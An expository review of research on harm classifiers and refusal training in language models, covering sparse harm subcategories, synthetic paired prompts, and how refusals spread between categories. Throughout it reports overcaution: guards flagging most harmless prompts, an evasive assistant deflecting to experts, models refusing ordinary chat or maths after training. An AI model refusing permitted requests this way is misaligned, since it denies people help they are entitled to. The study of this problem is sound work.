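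The team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which texts people label. Each round of one experiment scored 500,000 production texts and selected about 2,000, including some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Threatening hate made up 0.67% of the selected texts, 22 times its 0.03% share of a random sample. That was still only about 13 examples per round, roughly as many as household chemistry has.

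A separate experiment compared training data. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means the classifier ranks every text in the category above all others.

| Category | 90,000 public texts | With 69,000 synthetic texts added | With 60,000 labelled production texts also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Threatening hate | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
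| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Threatening hate scored about as well as its parent category, hate, throughout, while graphic violence always scored far below its parent, violence. One likely reason is that threatening hate shares slurs and targets with other hate, whereas much of the violence category consists of threats, which need not describe injuries. The synthetic texts, created to correct errors in judging hate, raised the score for violence slightly but nearly halved the score for graphic violence, a drop that a developer who checked only the parent category would have missed.

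The scores for severe subcategories are rough, however. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. If its mix matched random traffic, it contained about 14 examples of graphic violence and two of threatening hate.

Unlabelled production text raised the score for graphic violence more than synthetic text did. The team trained the shared network so that a second network could not distinguish public text from production text, which favours features that work on both. With only public labels, this raised the score for graphic violence from 0.17 to 0.45. After the team added labelled production text, the technique still raised the score for graphic violence but slightly lowered the score for hate. Unlabelled text also improved results in the sexism competition.

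### Guards tested on topics removed from training

A new subcategory may have no examples in real traffic for active learning to find. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested how LEG handles topics missing from its training data. LEG is a small guard that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words behind its decision. They picked four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, removed every training example of them, and retrained the guard. They compared its F1 scores on those topics with those of a guard trained on all the data.

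| Topic | F1, full training | F1, topic removed | Harmful prompts caught, full training | Harmful prompts caught, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

The last two columns are calculated from the F1 scores, assuming that each topic's test contains only harmful prompts. This seems likely because WildGuardMix assigns risk topics only to unsafe prompts. The smallest test that fits both copyright scores has 31 prompts, of which the guard would have caught 24 with full training and 14 without it. A loss of ten prompts is hard to attribute to chance, but differences of about a point in the other rows mean little.

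#### Why copyright differs

The guard's training data still included categories closely related to some of the removed topics. For example, when Islam and Surdeanu removed "disseminating false or misleading information", a category about causing material harm through misinformation remained. But no remaining category was about copying protected work.

Copyright violations may also lack a common signal of harm. A request for the full text of a novel looks like a request for any other text, and it is a violation only if someone still holds the rights. LEG's results are consistent with this. Even with full training, the words it marked had an F1 score of 47.7 for copyright, compared with 67.6 to 85.8 for the other 13 risk topics in the test set.

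The way the researchers removed the topics could have added to the drop. If risk topics label only unsafe prompts, harmless prompts about books and songs probably stayed in the training data. The guard would then have learned to treat those subjects as safe, which leads to under-refusal.

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behavior instead of memorizing topic-specific words. The results for three topics support this, but individual words still matter a great deal. When the researchers hid the three words that LEG most confidently marked as unsafe, the F1 score of the guard trained on WildGuardMix fell from 87 to 77 on WildGuardMix and from 84 to 47 on Aegis2.0.

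A classifier's training on other harm categories would probably transfer well to household chemistry requests that express an intent to hurt someone, such as asking for help making a neighbour ill. It might transfer as badly as it does to copyright when someone asks for a cleaning mixture without knowing it is dangerous, because nothing in the request signals malice.

#### No evidence about false alarms

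Because harmful prompts alone cannot reveal over-refusal, high scores on removed topics say nothing about borderline-benign prompts.

LEG's false alarm rate can vary widely even when its F1 score barely changes. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The 86-million-parameter version of LEG wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 40% after training on Aegis2.0, although its F1 scores on the two datasets' own test sets were almost the same, at 86.9 and 86.6. Islam and Surdeanu report false alarms only for fully trained guards, so the guard that still caught every violent prompt might also have started flagging more harmless ones.

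#### What removing a topic measures

Removing a topic from a guard's training data doesn't remove it from the pretrained language model the guard is built on. LEG starts from DeBERTa, which had already learned about violence and fraud from general text. Leaving out a topic is still a fair test for a developer who has no labelled examples of a familiar topic, since real guards also start from pretrained models. It is weaker evidence about a drug or scam that appeared after pretraining.

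The test also covers only the case where a guard has no examples of a category and has to rely entirely on other categories. It cannot show how much less the guard should rely on them once it has twelve examples. It also doesn't reproduce the structure of a harm taxonomy, because Islam and Surdeanu removed four whole topics rather than a narrow subcategory whose parent stayed in the data.

A closer test would take a subcategory with thousands of examples, keep the training data for its sibling subcategories, and train separate guards with none, twelve and a hundred of the subcategory's own examples. It would test each guard on harmful prompts and on harmless ones with similar wording. If the guards needed few examples to recognize the harmful prompts but many to allow the harmless ones, inheritance would be causing over-refusal that a test like Islam and Surdeanu's cannot detect.

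### Categories defined in writing

A developer can also add a whole category without retraining if the guard reads its rules at run time. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an image guard on nine kinds of harm and a safe category, then tested it on eight new categories: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each new category, they gave the guard a written policy and four examples, which were text descriptions because harmful images are hard to obtain.

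The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and much better than two other specialized guards. However, several of the categories were not entirely new, because the training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which covers guns and cocaine, and one for disasters and emergencies, which probably includes fires, so gambling and cults are better tests of adaptation.

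Specialized training can make a guard model worse at following new definitions. Xu and colleagues found that the 2-billion-parameter version of SafeVision kept using its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones. They tried to prevent this by writing six different question-and-answer pairs for each training image, so that the model would keep training on how to interpret images and policies instead of learning one fixed response.

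#### Training under one policy and testing under another

Besides adding new categories, a deployment may reverse an existing rule. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* with 62 pairs of images. They edited each unsafe image to remove only the harmful part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive policy, L1, allows every image. The strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

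The team trained a vision-language model under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They used either supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce correct answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. The scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the rest.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
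| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The zeros are understandable given the training data. Every correct answer under L1 is "safe", so supervised training taught the model to give that answer regardless of the policy. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes a guard on a dozen examples from a rare subcategory and all of them are harmful, the guard may learn to refuse the whole topic.

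Supervised training on L5 did less damage. It raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered L1 accuracy by about 7, or roughly eight images. Piao and colleagues describe the losses on L1 and L2 as severe, but the untrained model was already poor on both. Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse, mostly because it changed the model little. Using it to train on L5 raised the L5 score by less than 3 points.

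The L1 column also measures over-refusal, because the policy permits every image and any flag is a false alarm. The untrained model flagged about half the images. The policy does mention incitement and targeted harassment as limits, which may explain some of these flags, but the model also seems to have kept many of its own assumptions about what is unsafe. A written exemption for household chemistry could fail in the same way, even if it is clearly worded.

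### A few examples in the prompt

A developer can also avoid retraining by putting labelled examples in the prompt. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge YouTube videos from their titles. Half the videos were harmless, and the rest covered six kinds of harm, including clickbait and addictive content.

Without examples, four older language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, were 65% to 70% accurate. OpenAI's moderation service reached 56% and Google's Perspective API 50%. Perspective's precision and recall imply that it caught 98% of the harmful videos but also flagged about 97% of the harmless ones. Both services were built for other definitions of harm, while the language models received a definition of the task and could adjust to it. The comparison therefore mostly shows how fixed classifiers perform on a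 new taxonomy.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that adding as few as eight examples further improved the language models' accuracy. Their method chooses the examples that best cover each video's content and places the most relevant ones last, so it needs a larger labelled pool to choose from. With only twelve household chemistry prompts, nearly every request would get the same eight examples, and the benefit could be smaller.

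When Xu and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to ten, the larger SafeVision model improved up to four examples and then got worse, perhaps because the examples influenced its output too much. The scores of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 hardly changed. SafeVision also did better with examples that explained why an item belonged to a category than with the category's name alone.

For household chemistry, the four examples with explanations could be two harmful requests and two harmless questions about storage and accidents. These would show the guard model where the subcategory's boundary lies, which harmful requests alone would not. A developer could keep the other eight prompts for testing.

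### Synthetic prompts on both sides of the boundary

Training the guard on synthetic data changes its weights, so this method can use far more examples than fit in a prompt. The results depend on who labels the data and how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones.

OpenAI's team tried training on generated text in two ways. For subcategories that stayed sparse after several rounds of active learning, they generated text from a few real examples and had people label it, which clearly improved performance. They also generated twice as much text as they had labelled data and labelled each text according to the prompt that produced it, without checking the output. This made the classifier worse. They suspect that noisy labels do more damage once a developer has good data, which suggests that unchecked text might still help a subcategory with almost no data.

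Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used technical vocabulary to train *ExpGuard*, a guard meant to catch requests that general guards miss. They collected 2,646 terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around each. One was a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the finance term for reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. ExpGuard outperformed WildGuard, a widely used guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts from a test set that domain experts had labelled. Part of this gain probably arises because the test set comes from the same collection as ExpGuard's training data.

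The method could also teach a guard to over-refuse. One example labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on several platforms, even though, according to its explanation, this isn't always illegal. The harmless prompts are made differently, by turning Wikipedia articles into questions. A guard could learn to separate the two groups partly by style, and then flag a real user's harmless question because it is phrased less like an encyclopedia.

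#### How HaloGuard builds its pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses the problem of style by generating a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart together. The process has four main steps:

1. For each harmful subcategory, the taxonomy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, along with the legitimate uses most easily mistaken for harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.
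2. A language model writes both prompts in one call, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt and changing only the intent.
3. A second model checks each prompt against the written policy and rewrites it if it has drifted, for instance if a "harmless" prompt asks for operational details.
4. Both prompts, with all their translations and variants, go into the same part of the dataset. The team therefore never tests the guard on one half of a pair after training it on the other.

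The team also applies disguises such as role-play to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone doesn't indicate harm. In the finished dataset, 35% of prompts are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

A subcategory can still inherit too much caution from its policy. Each policy has a risk tier that determines how broad its harmless side is, and the harmless side for chemical weapons is narrow. If household chemistry belonged to that policy, its harmless prompts would probably have too little variety. Each counterpart also takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. Someone asking what to store apart under the sink isn't asking as a scholar or investigator, so the ordinary harmless prompts might have to cover this question.

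#### Do the pairs and the detail help?

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives two reasons for having 2,940 subcategories. A broad instruction makes a generator repeat a few typical cases, and a harmful class has to be narrow before it has an obvious harmless counterpart. Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence is a comparison with other guards, which also differ in base model, size and training data. This comparison cannot separate the effect of pairing harmful classes with harmless counterparts from the effect of using narrow subcategories, or show that 2,940 subcategories work better than the 490 categories above them.

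Early on, the HaloGuard team mistakenly translated only harmful prompts into other languages. The guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and became nearly certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. If a rare subcategory has only harmful examples, a guard could learn to associate the topic's vocabulary with harm in the same way.

OpenAI's classifier had made this error with far fewer examples. It tended to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts containing it were hateful. To correct such errors, the team used an early form of pairing. They filled insulting sentence templates with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group alone indicated hate. These were the synthetic texts that raised the score for hate from 0.42 to 0.55.

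Piao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of pairing unsafe images with edited safe counterparts. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on an existing guard dataset, and then on a version that included these pairs. The average score across the five policies was 45.6 with the original data and 49.4 with the pairs. Accuracy under L1 rose from 44% to 54%, which means fewer false alarms. But the model averaged 48.7 without any of this training, so the pairs mostly made up for the drop caused by the original data. The test was also small and made with the same editing method as the pairs.

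Pairing doesn't guarantee a low rate of false alarms either. After the HaloGuard team balanced the translations, the smaller model still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% in other language groups. It missed fewer than 9% of harmful prompts in every group. The team attributes the false alarms to sparse safety data, noting that only 29% and 30% of the training prompts in these two groups were harmful. But the share was even lower for East Asian and European languages, which had far fewer false alarms. The base model's weaker performance in some languages may be a better explanation. If so, a guard might also flag too many harmless prompts in technical subjects where its base model performs poorly.

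### Choosing a remedy for twelve examples

None of these experiments compares a written definition, examples in the prompt and synthetic pairs on the same rare subcategory, so the choice among them depends on what each requires and how it tends to fail.

A written definition takes the least work to try and is the easiest option to reverse. It suits a subcategory like household chemistry, where the developer already knows how the rule should differ from the parent's. If the definition doesn't change the guard's labels, a few examples with explanations may make the distinction clearer, though a small guard may keep applying its old categories. Synthetic pairs take more work, but they are worth it when the guard can't identify the subject or reacts to its vocabulary, because changing the prompt may not fix either problem.

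The real prompts are more valuable for checking these remedies than for training, because adding twelve prompts to thousands of synthetic ones will hardly affect the guard. A developer who holds them back can use them to check whether the synthetic prompts resemble what people actually ask. Household chemistry's eight harmless prompts are especially useful for this, since a definition or generator that keeps the parent category's assumptions is likely to fail on them first.

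## Experiments on how refusals in language models spread between harm categories

Retraining a guard model changes only what an application blocks. A language model that is itself trained to refuse uses the same parameters for every harm category and every ordinary request, so training meant for one category can affect others. For example, training a model to answer more questions about cleaning products may also make it answer more questions about poisons, and training it to refuse more questions about poisons may make it refuse ordinary questions about cleaning products.

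### Lowering refusals in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, lowered a model's refusals in one domain, either cybersecurity or a broader domain they call "safety", and measured the effect on seven domains. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that Mistral-7B, a small open model, refused. The last column is for a version also trained on refusals from the other domains and on ordinary harmless instructions.

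| Domain | Original model | Cybersecurity lowered | Safety lowered | Safety lowered, with examples from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
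| Harmless prompts (XSTest) | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 38 |

Lowering safety refusals cut cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 10% and bias refusals from 96.5% to 39.5%. Lowering cybersecurity refusals had a smaller effect, cutting safety refusals from 94% to 64% and leaving bias refusals almost unchanged. Qwen-7B, the other model in the study, showed the same pattern. Lowering its safety refusals cut cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13% and bias refusals from 100% to 62%, while lowering its cybersecurity refusals cut safety refusals only from 98% to 91%.

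Over-refusal fell along with the refusals developers would want to keep. After the change to safety, Qwen refused 10.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 51.5%. Examples from the other domains then brought cybersecurity refusals back up to 55%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only to 18%. The two kinds of refusal are therefore linked, but training can partly separate them.

The asymmetry resembles inheritance, in which changes to a broad category affect narrower ones more than the reverse, although no taxonomy places the other six domains under "safety". The 637 safety prompts come from four general benchmarks, while the cybersecurity prompts come from one test suite, and the effects of more varied examples might spread further however the domains are related. Mushtaq and colleagues instead link the spread to how similarly the model represents the domains internally.

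The smaller effect, the 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals after a change to cybersecurity alone, is the main concern for a developer who wants to relax one subcategory. Making the model more willing to answer household chemistry questions could also make it refuse too little elsewhere in "dangerous chemicals", and tests of household questions wouldn't reveal it.

Adding the same number of examples from each affected domain helped some domains more than others. In Mistral, cybersecurity recovered completely, but bias regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost. A fixed number of examples per category therefore does not guarantee equal protection, and a rare subcategory may not have that many examples.

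These results come from two models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading models, and larger models might separate the domains better. The bias test covers only religion, and the toxicity test covers only text about women. Chance can also affect the results. In experiments with a different kind of training, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that changing only the random seed shifted the share of harmful requests a model answered by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Mistral's 57-point fall in cybersecurity refusals is much larger than that, but Qwen's 7-point fall in safety refusals may be noise.

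### Adding refusals of one kind

Newly trained refusals can also spread. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions about events after its training data ended. These refusals have nothing to do with harm, so it is easy to see when the model gives them to the wrong questions.

With as few as 200 such refusals in the training data, the model also refused more questions of other kinds. When the team used only refusals and no answerable questions about dates, the refusal rate rose from about 0% to 15% on general trivia, which the model should have answered, and from about 40% to 50% on other requests that it should decline.

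Jain and colleagues then added one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal, and refusals of other kinds no longer increased. The added questions were similar enough to the refused ones for the model to learn the difference.

### How harmless cues become linked to refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers, which are harmless cues in harmful training examples. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception makes the request harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with making videos, endorsing products or asking for help.

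To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests without the harmful part. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o also had to answer the new version rather than refuse it. It then wrote paraphrases progressively less like the original, ending in this case with a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

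Xue and colleagues tested these requests on a version of Llama 3 that refused almost no requests before the new training, so nearly all the refusals came from that training. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training on harmful examples only | After training with harmless examples given 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
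| Rewritten without the harm | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| May omit one detail | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| May omit several details | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

After training on harmful examples alone, the model refused almost everything in the test. Adding harmless examples reduced these refusals, but least for the harmless requests that most resembled harmful ones. In household chemistry, this would affect people who ask how to store the same products that the harmful prompts name.

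#### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

The remedy is to train the model to answer the rewritten requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a similar idea when it pairs harmful and harmless prompts for a guard model. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched requests with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They tried both supervised training and reinforcement learning, in which a rule checks the model's replies and rewards safe ones. These are percentages for the Llama 3 model:

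| Test | Before training | Supervised, general examples | Supervised, matched examples | Reinforcement, general examples | Reinforcement, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 | 18 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

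The supervised comparison probably overstates the remedy's benefit, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has failed so obviously that a developer would fix it before release. Reinforcement learning gives a fairer comparison, because the model trained with general examples still handled maths and ordinary chat well. Matched examples cut refusals of harmless counterparts from 67% to 18%, but they also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 8% to 25%. The 25% figure may be somewhat too high, since the test counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

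The harmless examples have to match closely, because small changes to them can greatly increase over-refusal with a modest gain in caution. When Xue and colleagues replaced the closest rewrites with paraphrases that could omit one detail, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55% under supervised training, and answers to harmful requests fell from 8% to 3%.

Harmless questions about laboratory poisons are probably too different from household chemistry questions to prevent over-refusal on them. Each of the four harmful prompts in the household chemistry subcategory could be the basis for a similar harmless one, and the eight harmless prompts already concern the right products. This is a good reason to train on some of those prompts, although they could then not be used for testing.

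### Choosing a small set of safety examples

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that lightweight fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven chat models. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Fine-tuning on datasets for a single task, such as solving maths problems, mostly changed that share by only a few points.

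Developers often mix in safety examples to prevent this loss. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which examples to choose when only a few can be included. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483 that a language model had sorted into harm categories.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing safety examples: at random, equally from each category, and equally from each category using only refusals of harmful requests. The third was included because the pool also contained other kinds of safe reply. A scoring model then rated the fine-tuned model's replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

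| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Covering the categories equally made little difference at 50 or 100 examples and helped most at 150. Choosing only refusals added a larger gain at 100. By 500 examples, the selection method hardly mattered. In the middle of the range, quantity mattered much more than selection, and 250 random examples gave a lower harm score than 150 carefully chosen ones.

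The advantage of choosing refusals from every category also appeared in four other models. With 50 examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.14, compared with 1.28 when the examples were chosen at random. This result is more direct evidence about preserving a model's existing refusals than the main experiment, because that experiment seems to have used the base version of Llama 2, which had little safety training to lose.

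If 150 examples are spread over 14 categories, each gets about eleven, close to the twelve for household chemistry. The harm scores don't show whether that many examples are enough for a category. They are averages over all 14 categories, so a rare category could have gained nothing while the others improved. Even if it did improve, the gain could have come mainly from refusals in other categories, as Mushtaq and colleagues' results would predict.

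Choosing only refusals can make a model over-refuse, which the harm score can't measure. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest rose as they added safety examples, and the work on refusal triggers suggests why. In household chemistry, a refusals-only rule would select from the four harmful prompts and discard the eight harmless ones. It would be safer to draw equally from each category and include a close harmless counterpart for each refusal, though Pham and colleagues did not test this combination.

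### Giving categories different behavior within one model

Researchers have tried giving each harm category its own refusal threshold, written rule or form of reply within one language model, and these approaches have failed in different ways.

#### Separate thresholds

Jain and colleagues add a marker, which they call a refusal token, to the start of each reply in the training data. Each category of refusal has its own marker, and ordinary answers have another. The model learns to predict the marker before writing its reply, so the marker's probability serves as a score for that kind of refusal. An operator can make the model refuse one category more or less often by changing the threshold for that marker's probability, without retraining.

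The experiment used a dataset with five categories of request that a model should decline, divided into 26 subcategories. Two categories had low refusal rates: requests that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer. Lowering the thresholds for these two raised their refusal rates from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, respectively. The refusal rate for similar but acceptable requests stayed at about 12%. In a model with a single marker for all refusals, lowering the threshold raised the refusal rate for acceptable requests from 13% to 23%.

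The improvement is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because the team chose the thresholds using the same questions it used to report the results. The separation also failed when categories overlapped. Turning off the marker for requests that treat the model as a person had little effect, because many of those requests gave the model another reason to refuse. For instance, a question about which stocks to buy also requires current prices and might count as unsafe financial advice, so the model produced a different marker.

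A household chemistry marker could have the same problem. If the model also associates the question with self-harm or weapons, it could still refuse under one of those categories despite a higher threshold for household chemistry. It is also unclear whether a model could learn a reliable marker from twelve examples. Only one of the five categories in the experiment concerned safety, and it used a single marker for all harms.

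#### General and specific principles

A developer can instead write a rule for each category or one general rule for all of them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches at Anthropic. In constitutional AI, a language model reads two replies and chooses the better one according to a written principle. Its choices train a second model to score replies, and developers use those scores to train the final assistant.

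The specific principles targeted five undesirable traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general principles were different ways of asking which reply was best for humanity. In one comparison, the questions and candidate replies were identical, so only the principles could explain a difference in results.

On most traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. The exception was an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where the scoring model scored the harmless reply higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity. Similarly, a subcategory may need its own rule when the parent category's purpose doesn't make the right treatment clear, even if the parent's rule works well for the other subcategories.

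General principles worked well for these traits only in the largest scoring model, which had 175 billion parameters. An assistant trained with these principles but without data on helpfulness became evasive and refused too much, often declining to discuss a question and recommending human experts. When the training also rewarded helpfulness, the assistant was not evasive, and people rated it almost as harmless as one trained with explicit rules about harm.

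An automatic harmfulness score rated the evasive assistant the safest of the three compared. Human raters, whom the team had told to penalize evasion when both replies were harmless, gave it a lower score late in training. Choosing an assistant by the automatic score alone would therefore have favored the one that refused too much.

The traits in this study are things a model says about itself, so the results apply only by analogy to categories of user request. A further risk of a vague principle, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that a model fills in its meaning from training data and may favour the perspectives most common there, which is hard to detect before release. If text about dangerous chemicals mostly concerns weapons and poisonings, a model told only to avoid harm may apply the same caution to a question about oven cleaner.

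#### Replies suited to the category

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, wrote supportive refusals for suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. Each reply declines the request, suggests a brief way to calm the situation or reflect on it, refers the person to a suitable service, and ends with encouragement. The dataset's 8,019 examples are based on only 14 handwritten replies, and the number per category ranges from 326 for sexual crimes to 2,578 for suicide and self-harm.

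The team gave Qwen 3.5 27B this behavior either by describing it in a detailed prompt or by fine-tuning the model on the examples. A language model rated the replies to 500 new prompts for refusal, psychological approach, referral to services and relevance to the person's situation. The average score out of 100 was 72 with a generic prompt, 92 with the detailed prompt and 83 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model almost always refused and referred the person to services, but it scored lower on relevance than the original model.

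The fine-tuned model applied its crisis template too broadly. It treated some factual questions as emergencies, and sometimes responded to victims or witnesses as though they planned to hurt someone. Barmina and colleagues attribute the drop in relevance to the limited variety of the replies. The human raters often disagreed about relevance, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The mistakes are still serious, because a generic offer of emotional support could delay help for someone who has just inhaled fumes from cleaning products.

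XSTest also contains harmful requests worded like its harmless ones. These are the percentages that each version refused:

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | 59 |
| Detailed prompt | 24 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.6 | 17 |

The detailed prompt made the model more cautious about both kinds of request, even though it told the model to answer educational questions. Fine-tuning instead caused severe under-refusal. Barmina and colleagues think the model had learned to refuse only within the five areas in its training data. But that doesn't explain why it refused every request in the basic version of SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 risk categories. The two tests used different judge models and prompt styles, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tested the fine-tuned model only on the five areas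 it was trained on would have seen almost perfect refusal.

For a rare subcategory, describing the desired reply in the prompt looks safer than fine-tuning on a few templates, because a developer can easily undo a change to the prompt.

### Judging the answer instead of the topic

With all these methods, the model still decides whether to refuse. OpenAI tried to make that decision less important by training models on the safety of their responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

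OpenAI's earlier model o3 shows what can go wrong when a model judges the request. It answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, with specific figures, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Its decision depended on the person's apparent intent, even though the answer would have been equally useful for causing harm in both cases.

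#### How the training works

The training begins with examples in which the model consults a written policy for the request's harm category. It then chooses among a full answer, a safe completion that gives only general information, and a refusal that explains why and offers alternatives. Next comes reinforcement learning, where each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

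reward = h × s

A detailed but clearly dangerous reply has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal may have s = 1 but a low h. In an invented example, the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a safe general explanation scores 0.6, so the explanation gets six times the reward and training favours it. A reply can also get a high h by offering a useful alternative, so training rewards the model for helping even when it can't do what the person asked.

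OpenAI changed its policy on illegal behavior to match. The test used to be whether the user asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can now describe common methods of car theft in general terms, but not give instructions. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

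The system therefore still uses harm categories. Each has its own policy, and a subcategory without one inherits its parent's standard for how much detail is safe. But a strict parent policy no longer has to mean refusing every request on the topic.

#### Results by intent and category

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, training data and general ability. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model grade the replies. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe replies.

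| Apparent intent of the user | Controlled pair: effect of safe completions | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | similar safety, slightly more helpful | safer and more helpful |
| Unclear | safer, slightly more helpful | safe replies up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | safe replies up 10 percentage points, more helpful |

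The safety gain on prompts with unclear intent is the best evidence for the method, because it appeared when only the safety training changed. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the grading scale, on which a flat refusal scores lowest and a refusal with useful alternatives scores higher. The grader also tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious, so some users whose prompts received that label may have had legitimate aims.

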